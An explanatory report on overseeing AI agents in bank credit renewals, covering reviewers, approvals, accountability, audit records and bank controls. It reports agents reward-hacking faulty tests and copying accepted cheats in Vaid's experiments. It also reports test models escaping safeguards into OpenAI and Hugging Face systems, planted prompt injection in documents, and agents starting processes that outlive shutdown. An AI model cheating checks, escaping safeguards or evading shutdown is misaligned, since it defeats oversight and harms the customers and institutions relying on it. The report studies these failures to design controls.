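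Lijo's experiment gives clearer evidence, because the right answers were known. A reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained one planted error. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

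The reviewer was following its instructions, which weighted checking and errors so that a full check was worthwhile only above a 4.5% error rate. The reviewer also corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The weakness was that the reviewer could decide how much to check based on a claim about the drafter. Lijo tested one model on one kind of task, but a bank can easily avoid this problem by using an ordinary program to require a lookup for every figure.

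An AI checker is useful as an extra source of warnings, especially if it uses another model, reads the original documents and forms its own view before it sees the memo it is checking. It should not be the only approver of a consequential action. Szpruch and colleagues separate approval from execution in their highest risk tier, and also call for two independent approvals where appropriate. Two copies of one model, given the same documents and policy text, could provide two approvals, but these would not be independent.

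### How cheating spread among agents in Vaid's experiments

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

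When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents without these labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

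An AI reviewer can reject almost every piece of code that cheats on a test and still not stop the cheating from spreading, because other agents can learn the method from the rejected code. In one experiment, a reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated anyway.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

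A bank can't use the 94% as a forecast for its own agents. All of the tasks in these experiments were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. About four-fifths of the agents used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

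The mechanism could still arise in the credit renewal. Suppose a program requires every figure in a memo to link to a source document but doesn't check that the document contains the figure. An agent might attach an irrelevant document, pass the check, and have its memo stored as an example for other agents. A fresh run for each renewal, which the bank needs anyway to keep customers' data apart, would help here too. The bank would also be prudent to keep rejected memos out of the material that agents read and to use only independently checked memos as examples. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work stops the spread, but removing it takes little effort.

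### The credit renewal redesigned

A process run by agents works better when it separates reading data from changing it, holds changes before they take effect, and uses officers where their judgment adds most. Copying the human process and putting the agent in the officer's place is the easiest approach, but it keeps steps that suited people and loses some of the protection that came from having several people involved.

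| Step | Copied from the staff process | Redesigned for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and read documents | One agent reads them and also has access to the lending system | A reading agent can open one firm's documents but can't change records or send anything |
| Calculate ratios | The agent calculates them in the memo | An ordinary program calculates them and compares sales with bank deposits |
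| Draft the memo | The agent drafts a memo and a recommendation | The reading agent does the same, and lists missing documents |
| Check the memo | A second copy of the agent rereads it | Programs check the exact rules; a different model checks the text against the documents |
| Approve | An officer approves all 400, mostly from summaries | Officers decide changed limits and exceptions; a standing rule renews routine cases |
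| Enter the limit | The agent enters it at once | A separate program stages the approved amount until the next morning |
| Notify the customer | The agent writes and sends a letter | A program fills in a fixed template after the change takes effect |
| Correct a mistake | An officer works out what happened and repairs it | The system restores the stored earlier limit, and an officer contacts the customer |
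| Handle a breakdown | Renewals wait | Existing limits continue for a short period while officers take urgent cases |

The reading agent passes only fixed fields, such as the customer number, the amount and the memo version, to the program that enters limits. Instructions planted in a tax document can't reach that program through those fields. They can still lead the agent to propose a wrong amount, so this separation does not replace the officer's review of changed limits.

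Suppose 300 of the 400 renewals keep their existing limit and pass every check, 80 involve a different limit, and 20 fail a check. At 15 minutes each, officers need 25 hours for the 100 cases that reach them. Reviewing a random sample of 20 routine cases adds five hours. The total is 30 hours, less than one working day for four officers, whereas approving every tool call would take 133 hours. Officers don't see the other 280 renewals, none of which changes a limit. But each renewal commits the bank for another year, so the credit department has to define carefully which firms qualify for the standing rule.

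Staging changes overnight lets the bank look at the whole day's changes together, which case-by-case approval doesn't. If the agent normally proposes increases for 40 firms a day and suddenly proposes them for 75, a program can hold the batch until somebody finds out why, even though each memo might have looked reasonable to the officer who approved it. Staging delays changes by up to a day, which hardly matters for a yearly renewal but would be a nuisance for a firm that needs cash that afternoon. An officer could release such a case early.

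Restoring a number doesn't always reverse a mistake. Human reviewers for *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, checked whether the wrong values were correct again, whether the agent had told the user about the error before fixing it, whether the user had agreed to the fix, and whether the agent had made other changes without consent. If the bank wrongly raised the bakery's limit to $80,000 and the owner has drawn the money, setting the limit back to $60,000 would meet only part of this standard. The owner may also need time to repay the difference. The change is therefore easiest to reverse before the customer can use the new limit, which is another reason to stage it.

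### Keeping staff able to take over

A bank that hands all renewals to an agent may find after two years that nobody can do them by hand. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy paper, warns that institutions can lose this fallback as people become less involved. It adds that an agent can remain "available" while behaving incorrectly, so a plan that starts only when the system goes offline would miss such failures. The bank also needs triggers such as too many errors in the random sample or an unexplained jump in proposed increases.

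The bank must have enough capacity to take over from the agent before a stoppage occurs. The agent normally completes 400 renewals a day. If the bank keeps ten officers, they can complete 80 a day by hand, so a five-day stoppage would leave a backlog of 1,600. With a daily cap of 500 renewals, the agent could then clear 100 of the backlog a day on top of its normal work, which would take 16 working days. Extending existing credit lines for 30 days would be more practical than hiring 40 officers at short notice, provided the contracts permit it and someone still reviews the firms in obvious difficulty.

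Each officer could also complete one renewal a day from the original documents, without seeing the agent's memo. This would take ten hours of staff time a day and keep the officers' skills current. It would also give the bank ten independent decisions a day to compare with the agent's, making the expense easier to justify than that of a drill that only maintains skills.

### Whether approval should stay mandatory for high-impact decisions

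Supporters of mandatory approval argue that a credit decision can depend on facts no rule anticipated. For example, a bakery whose sales fell because of roadworks outside may well be a better risk than its accounts suggest. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives final authority over bank loans to a loan officer or risk manager, who can consider circumstances such as a recent job change or temporary hardship. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, also found human judgment indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

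Speed is another reason to keep a person in the process. The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial authorities, said in June 2026 that autonomous AI introduces risks that can "materialise at great speed". A mandatory approval slows the agent down and gives the bank time to notice a problem. EU law also favours human involvement. The GDPR limits solely automated decisions, and the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, though this does not necessarily mean approving each decision.

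Opponents reply that a reviewer cannot keep up with the same speed. Szpruch and colleagues argue that instead of checking every decision, people should design the policy, set thresholds, review the monitoring evidence and step in when a run breaches a limit. IBM Promontory also considers reviewing every action by hand impractical. A process can include a delay without a reviewer, as the overnight staging does, and managers may trust a tired officer's signature more than they should.

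Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, wants strict limits on agents that manage clients' money. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, quotes him as saying that a family office doesn't approve each trade by an outside manager, and asking why an agent should have "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager". By this comparison, a person need not approve every trade an agent makes. The comparison works best for trades within a clear mandate and is weaker for loan refusals, because the applicant never agreed to the mandate.

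Human overrides can also make things worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who reviews only the cases in which a model is unsure. If the model leans towards granting a loan and the lender refuses it out of prejudice, the applicant is worse off than if the model had decided alone. Gaudeul and colleagues' results give empirical support to this concern. They support monitoring the officers' decisions as well as the agent's, but do not show that an agent would judge an unusual firm better than an officer would.

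Hardly anyone defends having people approve 16,000 tool calls, and few would let an agent make every large loan alone, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether officers catch mistakes that other controls miss, which a bank can measure by planting errors. For now, it seems reasonable to keep approval mandatory for refusals, reductions and large increases in credit. These decisions are few enough to review carefully, and a mistake can seriously hurt the customer or the bank. If officers consistently miss the planted errors even with enough time and the right documents, the bank should narrow what the agent may do before it considers removing the approval requirement.

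## Accountability, records and renewed approval

An officer's approval shows who agreed to a new credit limit, but not who must put things right if the limit is wrong. "Accountability" here covers three separate matters. The owner of the use case decides how the bank uses the agent and must fix it when it fails. The answerable party must explain the failure to the financial supervisor and may face a penalty. The third matter is who bears the financial loss.

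### Tracing one wrong credit limit

Suppose an officer approves a limit of $60,000 for the bakery, which had applied for $80,000. The agent runs on a software vendor's product, which uses another company's language model. The model provider has just released a new version, which the bank accepted without repeating its tests. With this version, the agent sometimes requests the amount the customer applied for instead of the amount the officer approved, and here it requests $80,000. The vendor's policy gate checks only that an approval exists, so the request goes through. The bakery draws the full amount and fails, and the bank loses $15,000 of the extra $20,000.

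| | Owns the use case | Answers to the bank's supervisor | Bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes, through the head of small-business lending | Yes | First, and in full unless it can recover some |
| Software vendor | No, only its product | Usually not | As far as its contract with the bank provides |
| Model provider | No, only its model | Usually not | Probably little, since the bank may have no contract with it |

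All three companies contributed to the error, but the bank alone owns the use case and is accountable for it. If the same error affects 50 firms, the bank loses $750,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $200,000, the bank would bear at least $550,000 of that loss, even if the bank could prove that the gate was faulty. The bakery's owner may also lose money if they guaranteed the credit line.

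Customers harmed by an AI system's mistake can usually claim compensation from the company that deployed the system. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong advice about a fare. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Personal accountability in the UK

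Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can hold individuals accountable as well as the bank. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority told a parliamentary inquiry that firms don't need a new senior role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer in many firms, because that role normally covers technology. This may not be enough in a case like the bakery's, where the lending side made a sound decision but the technology failed to enforce it, so the lending and technology managers could each blame the other. The bank should decide in advance which of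 them is responsible for the step between approval and execution.

Firms told regulators in 2023 that the existing regime was sufficient for AI, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23*. The industry body TheCityUK has since asked for more clarity, particularly where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. A committee of MPs wanted practical guidance by the end of 2026, and on 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice that cover governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, criticised the findings for revealing little about what regulators expect (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

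Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms using agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Technology companies may also become accountable themselves. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that some agent products may need FCA authorisation at launch, and others may come within the rules as they develop. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A vendor whose own agent finds the bakery a loan would therefore probably concern the FCA more than one that only supplies the bank's renewal software.

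### Dividing the work among the three lines

Szpruch and colleagues divide the work on agents among the business, the second line, and a security and operations team. The table adds internal audit and applies the division to the wrong limit.

| | Standing job | What could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| Business (first line) | Owns the use case, builds and tests it, monitors it | Repeating the tests before accepting the new model version |
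| Risk function (second line) | Sets standards of evidence and challenges the business | Requiring a test in which the requested and approved amounts differ |
| Security and operations | Decides which tools the agent may use, protects the logs, checks that the gates work | Sending the gate a false request and seeing whether it blocks it |
| Internal audit (third line) | Tests whether the other three did their jobs | Comparing a sample of new limits with the approvals behind them |

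Giving the agent's logs to security staff makes sense, because the team that runs the agent would otherwise control the evidence of its own mistakes. Security staff often belong to the first line of defence, so their work needs independent challenge too. If the vendor stores the logs, the bank needs a contractual right to a complete copy and should test that right before a dispute arises.

### What the agent register must hold

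The agent register lists every agent the bank runs. A name and an owner are not enough, because the same agent can become much more dangerous when somebody changes its login. Hsu and colleagues therefore describe a deployment by its whole configuration and the time at which that configuration was in force. A register entry for the renewal agent could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
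| Owner | Head of small-business lending, with a named deputy |
| Purpose and risk tier | Yearly renewal of small-business credit lines; Tier 3 |
| Model | Exact version, supplier, and where it runs |
| Software | Versions of the orchestration layer, the instructions and the gate's rules |
| Tools and permissions | Reads one firm's file; requests limit changes through the gate |
| Connections | Sub-agents, what the agent may delegate to them, and outside suppliers |
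| Approval | Who gave it, when it expires, and which changes end it |
| Status | Live, suspended or retired |

When the bank updates an entry, it has to keep the old version, since an investigator looking into an event from March needs to know what the agent could do at that time.

A register can also be wrong, so Hsu and colleagues want each field to show whether somebody measured the value, checked it against the actual settings, took it from a document or merely attested to it. If the policy allows only read access but the agent's login also lets it write, the entry should show the conflict.

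The consultancy Deloitte proposes a fuller record, called the Specification, which covers an agent's whole life and includes the reasons for each judgement about its risk. Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* suggests judging the record by whether a reviewer can reach a decision from it without asking the agent's owner. The release process would also block any agent that lacks approval and automatically enter each new agent in the bank's inventory. This should work better than relying on teams to remember to register their agents, although it would still miss any agent that an employee builds outside the release process.

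### What an outsider needs to reconstruct a run

The register describes the agent, but an examiner who asks about the bakery six months later needs the record of one run. It should contain:

- the versions of the model, instructions, rules and thresholds in force at the time
- each tool call and what the tool returned then, because the same query may give a different answer now
- what each agent passed to the next, including drafts
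- the result of every check, with the value it tested and the threshold
- each approval, with the approver, the amount and the version of the memo
- the credit limit before and after the change

With this record, an examiner can see that the officer approved $60,000, the agent requested $80,000, and the gate checked only whether an approval existed. A log entry reading "limit changed after approval" would be accurate but wouldn't show the error. The record also has to be hard to alter without detection, as in SAFR's audit log.

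The agent's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not describe what produced the decision. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) defines the value of an explanation as the share of important steps that the record covers, multiplied by how faithfully the record reflects them, so recording more steps adds no value if faithfulness is zero.

### Han's experiments on repeating decisions

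Han's August 2026 study asks whether a bank can also repeat an old decision. It defines a "verifiability gap" as

G = max(0, required verification − available verification)

The required amount of evidence rises with the agent's authority, so a record that is enough for a drafting agent may be inadequate for one that refuses loans. The formula is mostly conceptual, since Han does not measure the gap for any real decision. The four studies instead test ways the available evidence can shrink.

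The first study gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, released over 185 days. The second version's usual answer matched the first's in every case, but the third and fourth each matched it in only 29 cases (91%). All the changed answers were more cautious, and the third and fourth versions differed from the first on different cases. The new answers may well have been better, but an auditor using a newer version could not recover the old ones.

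The second study used the same small model throughout and varied the number of agents working on each case. One agent and a chain of ten disagreed on 16 of the 32 cases, although each arrangement gave the same answers every time it was run. Rearranging agents can therefore change a bank's lending policy without anyone deciding to change it.

The third study, by Han, used a conventional credit-scoring formula rather than a language model. Han retrained the formula on more data and compared the old and new versions on 1,937 real applications. They ranked borrowers almost equally well (0.7901 and 0.7899 on a standard measure), but 23 decisions changed. In one case, the risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the bank's 0.55 cutoff for refusal, so the refusal became a referral to a person. Reproducing and explaining the original refusal required the preserved old version.

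The fourth study shows why a bank has to check that its agent still distinguishes good applications from bad ones, as well as that it gives repeatable answers. With randomness switched off, a small model repeated every answer and every word of its record on 32 real applications. However, it had approved all 32, including 12 that the earlier scoring formula rejected.

Han concludes that banks should keep an "evidence bundle" for each decision. Besides the records listed above, the bundle would include the model itself and the settings that control its randomness, so that someone could rerun the decision.

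### What a hosted model prevents the bank from keeping

A bank that uses a model over the internet can save what it sent and received, but not the model itself. It also depends on the provider for the settings needed to repeat a run. Han couldn't set Claude Opus 5's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, and Anthropic's service never let users fix the random seed.

Fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee the same answer every time. One of 320 runs on a hosted Claude Haiku model differed from the usual verdict, while a small model on Han's own machine gave the usual verdict all 320 times. Han rightly treats the deviation as evidence that answers can vary, not as an estimate of how often they do.

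The bank could keep each version if it ran a model with downloadable weights itself. Otherwise, Han advises delegating less to the agent.

That advice seems too strict for many decisions. A bank can't rerun a loan officer's decision either, and supervisors have long accepted good files and the officer's explanation. An agent can't reliably explain its decision months later, so its file has to be better than an officer's. With such a file, the bank can explain the bakery's wrong limit without rerunning the model. Rerunning matters more when the dispute is about the model's judgement, such as whether it would have refused the same firm in a different neighbourhood.

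Most of Han's multi-agent tests used models with three or eight billion parameters, far weaker than those a bank would choose in late 2026. Adding agents also lengthened the text and increased the number of calls, so the tests can't show which of these three changes affected the decisions.

### Weak links between firms

Several companies may hold parts of the record. In the bakery's renewal, the bank has the approval, the vendor has the gate's result, and the model provider may have the only precise record of which model version was used. Han argues that the whole chain can be no easier to verify than its weakest important handoff. If each of the three companies keeps a complete record for 99% of runs, and their gaps are independent, about 97% of runs have a full record. At 400 renewals a day, about 12 would have an incomplete record.

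Many firms may also depend on the same supplier. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated credit assessments each year. More than a third of lenders sent over 99% of their assessments through a single provider. If such a provider replaced its system and kept no old version, many lenders could simultaneously lose the ability to repeat past decisions. Han found this dependence but no such loss, and did not test either claim about networks of firms.

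A bank can reduce its exposure by copying the data that crosses each boundary as it crosses. Its contracts should require advance notice of model changes and state how long suppliers keep their records. UK regulators consider that their existing outsourcing and third-party rules cover AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard, so a bank there has little excuse for leaving these measures to its suppliers.

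### Renewing approval by event and by calendar

Suppose the bank reapproves the agent every January, and the provider replaces the model in early February. The agent then works for 11 months under an approval written for the old model. At 400 renewals a day, it handles about 90,000 renewals in that time.

Renewal by event avoids this because the approval ends, wholly or in part, when something important changes. Szpruch and colleagues include among the triggers wider authority, signs of drift, incidents, and changes to the model, tools, instructions or memory. Even if the model stayed the same, the approval would end if the agent gained a tool for emailing customers or a workflow that let it skip the officer for small increases.

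Reviews triggered only by changes to the agent can miss changes outside it. Suppose the bank approved the agent while most small firms were growing, and then a recession begins. The model, tools, permissions and workflow are unchanged, so nothing triggers a review, even though last year's accounts have become a poor guide to whether a firm can repay. A yearly review that compares the agent's recommendations with actual defaults might detect this. Triggers also fail if the supplier changes something without telling the bank.

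Hsu and colleagues sensibly combine the two methods, so that an approval ends on a fixed date or at the first important change, whichever comes sooner. They also mention a stricter option, in which approval lapses after a set number of days unless somebody renews it using fresh information. To catch unannounced changes, the bank could rerun 100 old renewals every night. If an update changes 3% of decisions, there is a 95% chance that it changes at least one of the 100. Some answers will vary even without an update, so the bank has to compare the number of changed answers with the number on a normal night.

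Full reviews after every change would be expensive. If a bank has 50 agents that each change 20 times a year, and a review takes two days, it needs about nine full-time reviewers. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that void an approval from those that need partial retesting and those that don't affect the approval. Correcting a spelling mistake in a letter template should not require a two-day review, but someone has to make sure that staff don't describe larger changes as corrections.

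### Letting agents do the second line's reviews

Deloitte expects banks to deploy thousands of agents and argues that manual review would then become the main bottleneck. It proposes that the second line use "Risk Agents", each specialised in one type of risk, to make most decisions. They would read the Specification, rate the risk, judge whether the proposed controls reduce it enough, and send exceptional cases to people. Other agents would help the business complete the Specification and choose controls. The Risk Agents would themselves need approval through the same process.

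Under Deloitte's proposal, people would still judge very high-risk uses and be accountable for the Risk Agents' decisions. Independent assurance would stay manual "for now". Deloitte, which sells advice on such projects, reports no trial of the proposal and gives no evidence of how well it works.

The main objection is that the second line may not be independent. A Risk Agent, like any AI checker, may share weaknesses with the agent it reviews. In Deloitte's design, the agent that helps the business write the Specification also gets its questions from the Risk Agents, so the business learns what they check. This helps the business write a complete Specification, but it also makes it easier to write one that passes without making the agent any safer. A Risk Agent that reads only the Specification will also approve an agent described as read-only even if its login allows it to change data.

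Deloitte could reply that human review is often done by a tired person with a checklist and isn't careful independent challenge. An automated reviewer can also recheck every agent as soon as its Specification changes, which people can't do. But accountability weakens if one manager answers for hundreds of approvals that nobody read. Suppose Risk Agents decide 900 of 1,000 reviews and wrongly approve 18. If staff recheck a random 90 of those decisions, they will find about two errors. Submitting Specifications with known faults would reveal the error rate faster.

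A bank could reasonably let Risk Agents check that applications are complete, compare the Specification with the actual permissions, rerun tests and reject weak applications. It could let them approve Tier 1 uses once they have caught enough planted faults. Second-line staff should still approve anything that changes a credit limit, and the business should have no control over the Risk Agents' instructions.

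### Keeping full records without keeping too much personal data

An investigator wants a record of everything the agent saw, but the bank has a duty to limit the personal data it keeps. The bank can avoid much of this conflict if its logs refer to stored documents instead of copying them, because it usually has to keep a business customer's tax documents in the credit file anyway.

Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping version identifiers and selected evidence, along with hashes of the material. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters a tax return, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. Nobody can recover the tax return from its hash, so the bank can use the hash to prove which document the agent read only while it still has the document.

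A hash of a short piece of data can also reveal the data. A nine-digit tax number has only a billion possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The bank can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation and storing the key separately.

Some material, such as search results that the agent read but did not use, never enters the credit file. Deleting this material would protect people's privacy but could remove evidence that the agent saw another customer's figures. The bank could store it encrypted for a few months, give only investigators access, and keep it longer if somebody reports a problem.

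The bank should keep the documents behind a decision for as long as someone can challenge it, which is six years for most contract claims in England. After that, it can delete them and keep only the records of versions, checks and approvals. It can then no longer reconstruct the bakery's renewal in full, but it can still show who approved which amount and whether the gate worked.

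## What financial institutions have put in place

After incidents at technology companies in the summer of 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks began tightening the controls on their AI agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report of 23 November. Many of the changes, such as narrower access and separate credentials, resemble what researchers and standards bodies recommend.

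### The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Some experimental models that OpenAI was testing escaped the safeguards around the tests and gained access to systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models) and other organisations. The intrusion at Hugging Face compromised the company's infrastructure.

Banks also test agents before launch, so they have a similar weak point. A trial version of the credit renewal agent should have access only to old files and a dummy lending system. If the test network has a forgotten connection to the real lending system, a failed test could change a real customer's limit. After the incidents, several banks set up internal teams to study how the models got past their restrictions and whether the same could happen in their own systems.

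The table lists what the banks are doing, how many unnamed sources told Reuters about it, and what it could mean for the credit renewal.

| Control | Sources | In the credit renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what agents can access, separate them from critical systems, and get better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four | The agent that reads tax documents has no connection to the payment system |
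| Manage agents through existing identity and access programmes, restrict their credentials, and isolate test environments | Two | A test cannot change a real limit |
| Limit how long agents can work, and keep passwords and records out of their reach | One | A run that goes wrong ends by itself, and the agent cannot alter the log |
| Prepare to keep operating if an agent has to stop | One | Officers can take over urgent renewals |

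A time limit on each run is simple and fairly effective. If a normal renewal takes ten minutes and the renewal agent makes a tool call every 15 seconds, a half-hour limit lets the renewal finish but stops any run after 120 calls. Without the limit, a run that goes wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday could make 14,400 calls by 6 a.m. on Monday. The limit fails if the agent can start a new run itself.

The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) retells the Reuters report with more detail. Banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it created. The renewal agent, for example, might have scheduled a program to retry failed limit changes every night, and that program would keep running after the bank switched the agent off. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that has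 started using an employee's credentials. One sign would be an officer's login opening a file every few seconds at three in the morning.

Some of these controls existed before the summer and the banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them, so it is hard to say how much is new. Outsiders can't check which bank has done what because the sources are unnamed. The general account is reasonably credible because four people support it, but the claim about time limits comes from only one person.

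The incident also affected banks that had done nothing wrong. One source told Reuters that it had made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models. Naresh Raheja, a former OCC official and now an independent specialist in AI risk, said banks were putting "much greater emphasis" on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal.

### Pilots of Singapore's runtime checks

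The SAFR paper proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. It includes examples from trials in Singapore by Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with its private bank, Bank of Singapore, according to Fintech News Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia groups the applications into three areas.

| Area | What the agent does | Its boundary | Benefit described |
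|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and treasury | Carries out routine transactions | Mandates set in advance | Greater efficiency |
| Wealth management | Reviews documents and writes structured assessments | Narrowly defined tasks | Faster, more consistent compliance review |
| Client engagement | Produces insights about clients and drafts material for staff | Approved content | More productive contact with clients |

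Judging by their businesses, the payment companies probably belong in the first row, OCBC and Bank of Singapore in the second, and the insurer Manulife in the third. The payment agents have the most authority because they can act without a person within the mandate. In the other two areas, the agent prepares material for employees to use.

Restricting an AI agent to approved content doesn't limit which customer data it may read. An earlier Manulife tool in Singapore gave sales agents ideas for approaching each customer. DigiconAsia reported that the tool drew on the customer's last 12 months of engagement with the company, their life stage and needs, and recent news. If "engagement" includes insurance claims, such a tool could use a customer's illness to suggest a sales call, even if it wrote only approved content. To prevent this, an insurer would need to limit the purposes for which the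 tool could use claims data.

Law firm and news summaries of the pilots don't give error rates, so the table can only describe the benefits qualitatively. A useful result would include how many actions the checkpoint blocked and how many of those it should have blocked. Suppose it stops 50 of 10,000 payments. If 45 of the 50 were fraudulent or mistaken, the checkpoint is doing well, but if 45 were legitimate, it is mostly inconveniencing customers. The bank also has to check for fraudulent or mistaken payments among the 9,950 that went through. Singapore's new Future of Finance Institute will support more pilots and sandbox trials, which would be a good opportunity to publish these figures.

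On 4 March, Mastercard (2026) announced its first live, authenticated agent transaction in Singapore, with the banks DBS and UOB. An AI agent booked a ride to Changi Airport through the transport company hoppa. The transaction shows that the agent, the card network and the banks can complete a real payment together. It is almost no evidence of reliability, because one success is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

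Singapore's MindForge toolkit, published on 20 March 2026, may be more useful to a bank starting out. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, it supplements its handbook with case studies in which financial institutions describe their experiences and the lessons they learned. *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance* (Singh, 2026) counts 24 institutions behind the handbook, including DBS, HSBC, Standard Chartered and BlackRock. Lessons learned are usually more candid than press releases, but the institutions still chose which ones to share.

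Another Singapore handbook, on guardrails for generative AI, covers two common uses: extracting and summarising documents, and generating code. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, an accompanying spreadsheet describes each guardrail and where in the system's life cycle to apply it. The renewal agent extracts information from the bakery's tax return, so a bank could use the document extraction guardrails directly. They would not cover the later steps, in which the agent changes a limit or contacts the customer.

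### Named deployments

**Bank of Singapore** uses an agent to draft source-of-wealth reports, which private banks write to establish where a rich client's money came from, mainly to guard against money laundering. Like the credit memo, the report requires the agent to assemble a convincing account from many documents, and a mistake may be easy to miss. The Straits Times (2025) reported that relationship managers review and refine each draft before submitting it to internal review teams. OCBC also runs a central system that monitors the accuracy and consistency of all its generative and agentic models and checks for invented content.

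The bank cites less time spent on drafting as the gain, but the number of errors each reviewer finds would be more informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and each of the two reviewers would miss the error in 30% of them. If the reviews are independent, nine faulty reports get through. If both reviewers rely on the same persuasive draft and overlook the same errors, 30 do. The relationship manager also has a commercial reason to want the client accepted, so the second review is more important.

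**DBS** has described its controls in more detail than most banks have. Singh reports that a committee clears AI systems before deployment and that access to the bank's internal language model depends on the employee's role. If a live system crosses a set threshold on any performance metric, DBS's kill switches automatically withdraw the model, which then runs again in a shadow environment where its output affects nothing.

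An automatic switch reacts faster than a monthly report, and it doesn't depend on a manager's willingness to stop a profitable system. But it responds only to failures that show up in the metric. If the threshold for credit renewals were a 2% failure rate, an agent that got 1% wrong would keep running and produce four faulty renewals a day.

DBS valued its AI at about S$1 billion in 2025, across more than 430 uses and 2,000 models. It measured this against control groups, a considerably better method than comparing results before and after launch. Singh contrasts this with OCBC's report that wealth advisers who completed a generative AI training programme doubled their weekly client appointments and raised their revenue by 50%. Singh doubts those numbers because the period was short and keen advisers probably volunteered first. However, DBS's figure covers all its AI, so it doesn't isolate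 the contribution of agents, and neither bank's figures measure whether risk controls worked.

Singh heads a company that advises on AI deployment and writes enthusiastically about Singapore in the essay. Singh claims that in New York "the agents are pitch decks", whereas The News International reports that all the major US banks use agents. Singh also judges that SAFR closely matches what DBS already runs. DBS is not among the eight companies that PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names as co-developers of SAFR.

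Smaller banks are more likely to buy their controls than to build them. In May 2026, Fiserv, a US supplier of banking software, launched agentOS, a system for running agents across core banking, payments and customer service. It includes kill switches, human approval and audit trails. Six banks helped build it, and by August two institutions were testing a beta version. A common product could give a small bank better controls than it could build itself, though a flaw in the product would affect every bank that used it.

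### Documented failures

The best-documented problem in 2026 involved AI agents used by customers rather than by the banks themselves. Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reported in October that banks including JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were rushing to contain the risk. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, writes that these four banks and Citigroup had restricted or completely blocked outside agents because they found it hard to tell what the customer had authorised. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, considers this the right decision until agents can carry verifiable credentials.

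OCBC, too, has blocked outside agents such as Meta's Muse from its banking services, Koh and Chee (2026) reported on 6 December in *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*. The block is consistent with SAFR, which OCBC helped write, because SAFR's first check matches an agent to the institution's registry, where a customer's personal agent has no entry.

Criminals can also use agents against banks. According to Anand and colleagues, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Limits on a bank's own agents would not have kept that attacker out, but they might reduce what an intruder could do after taking over one of those agents.

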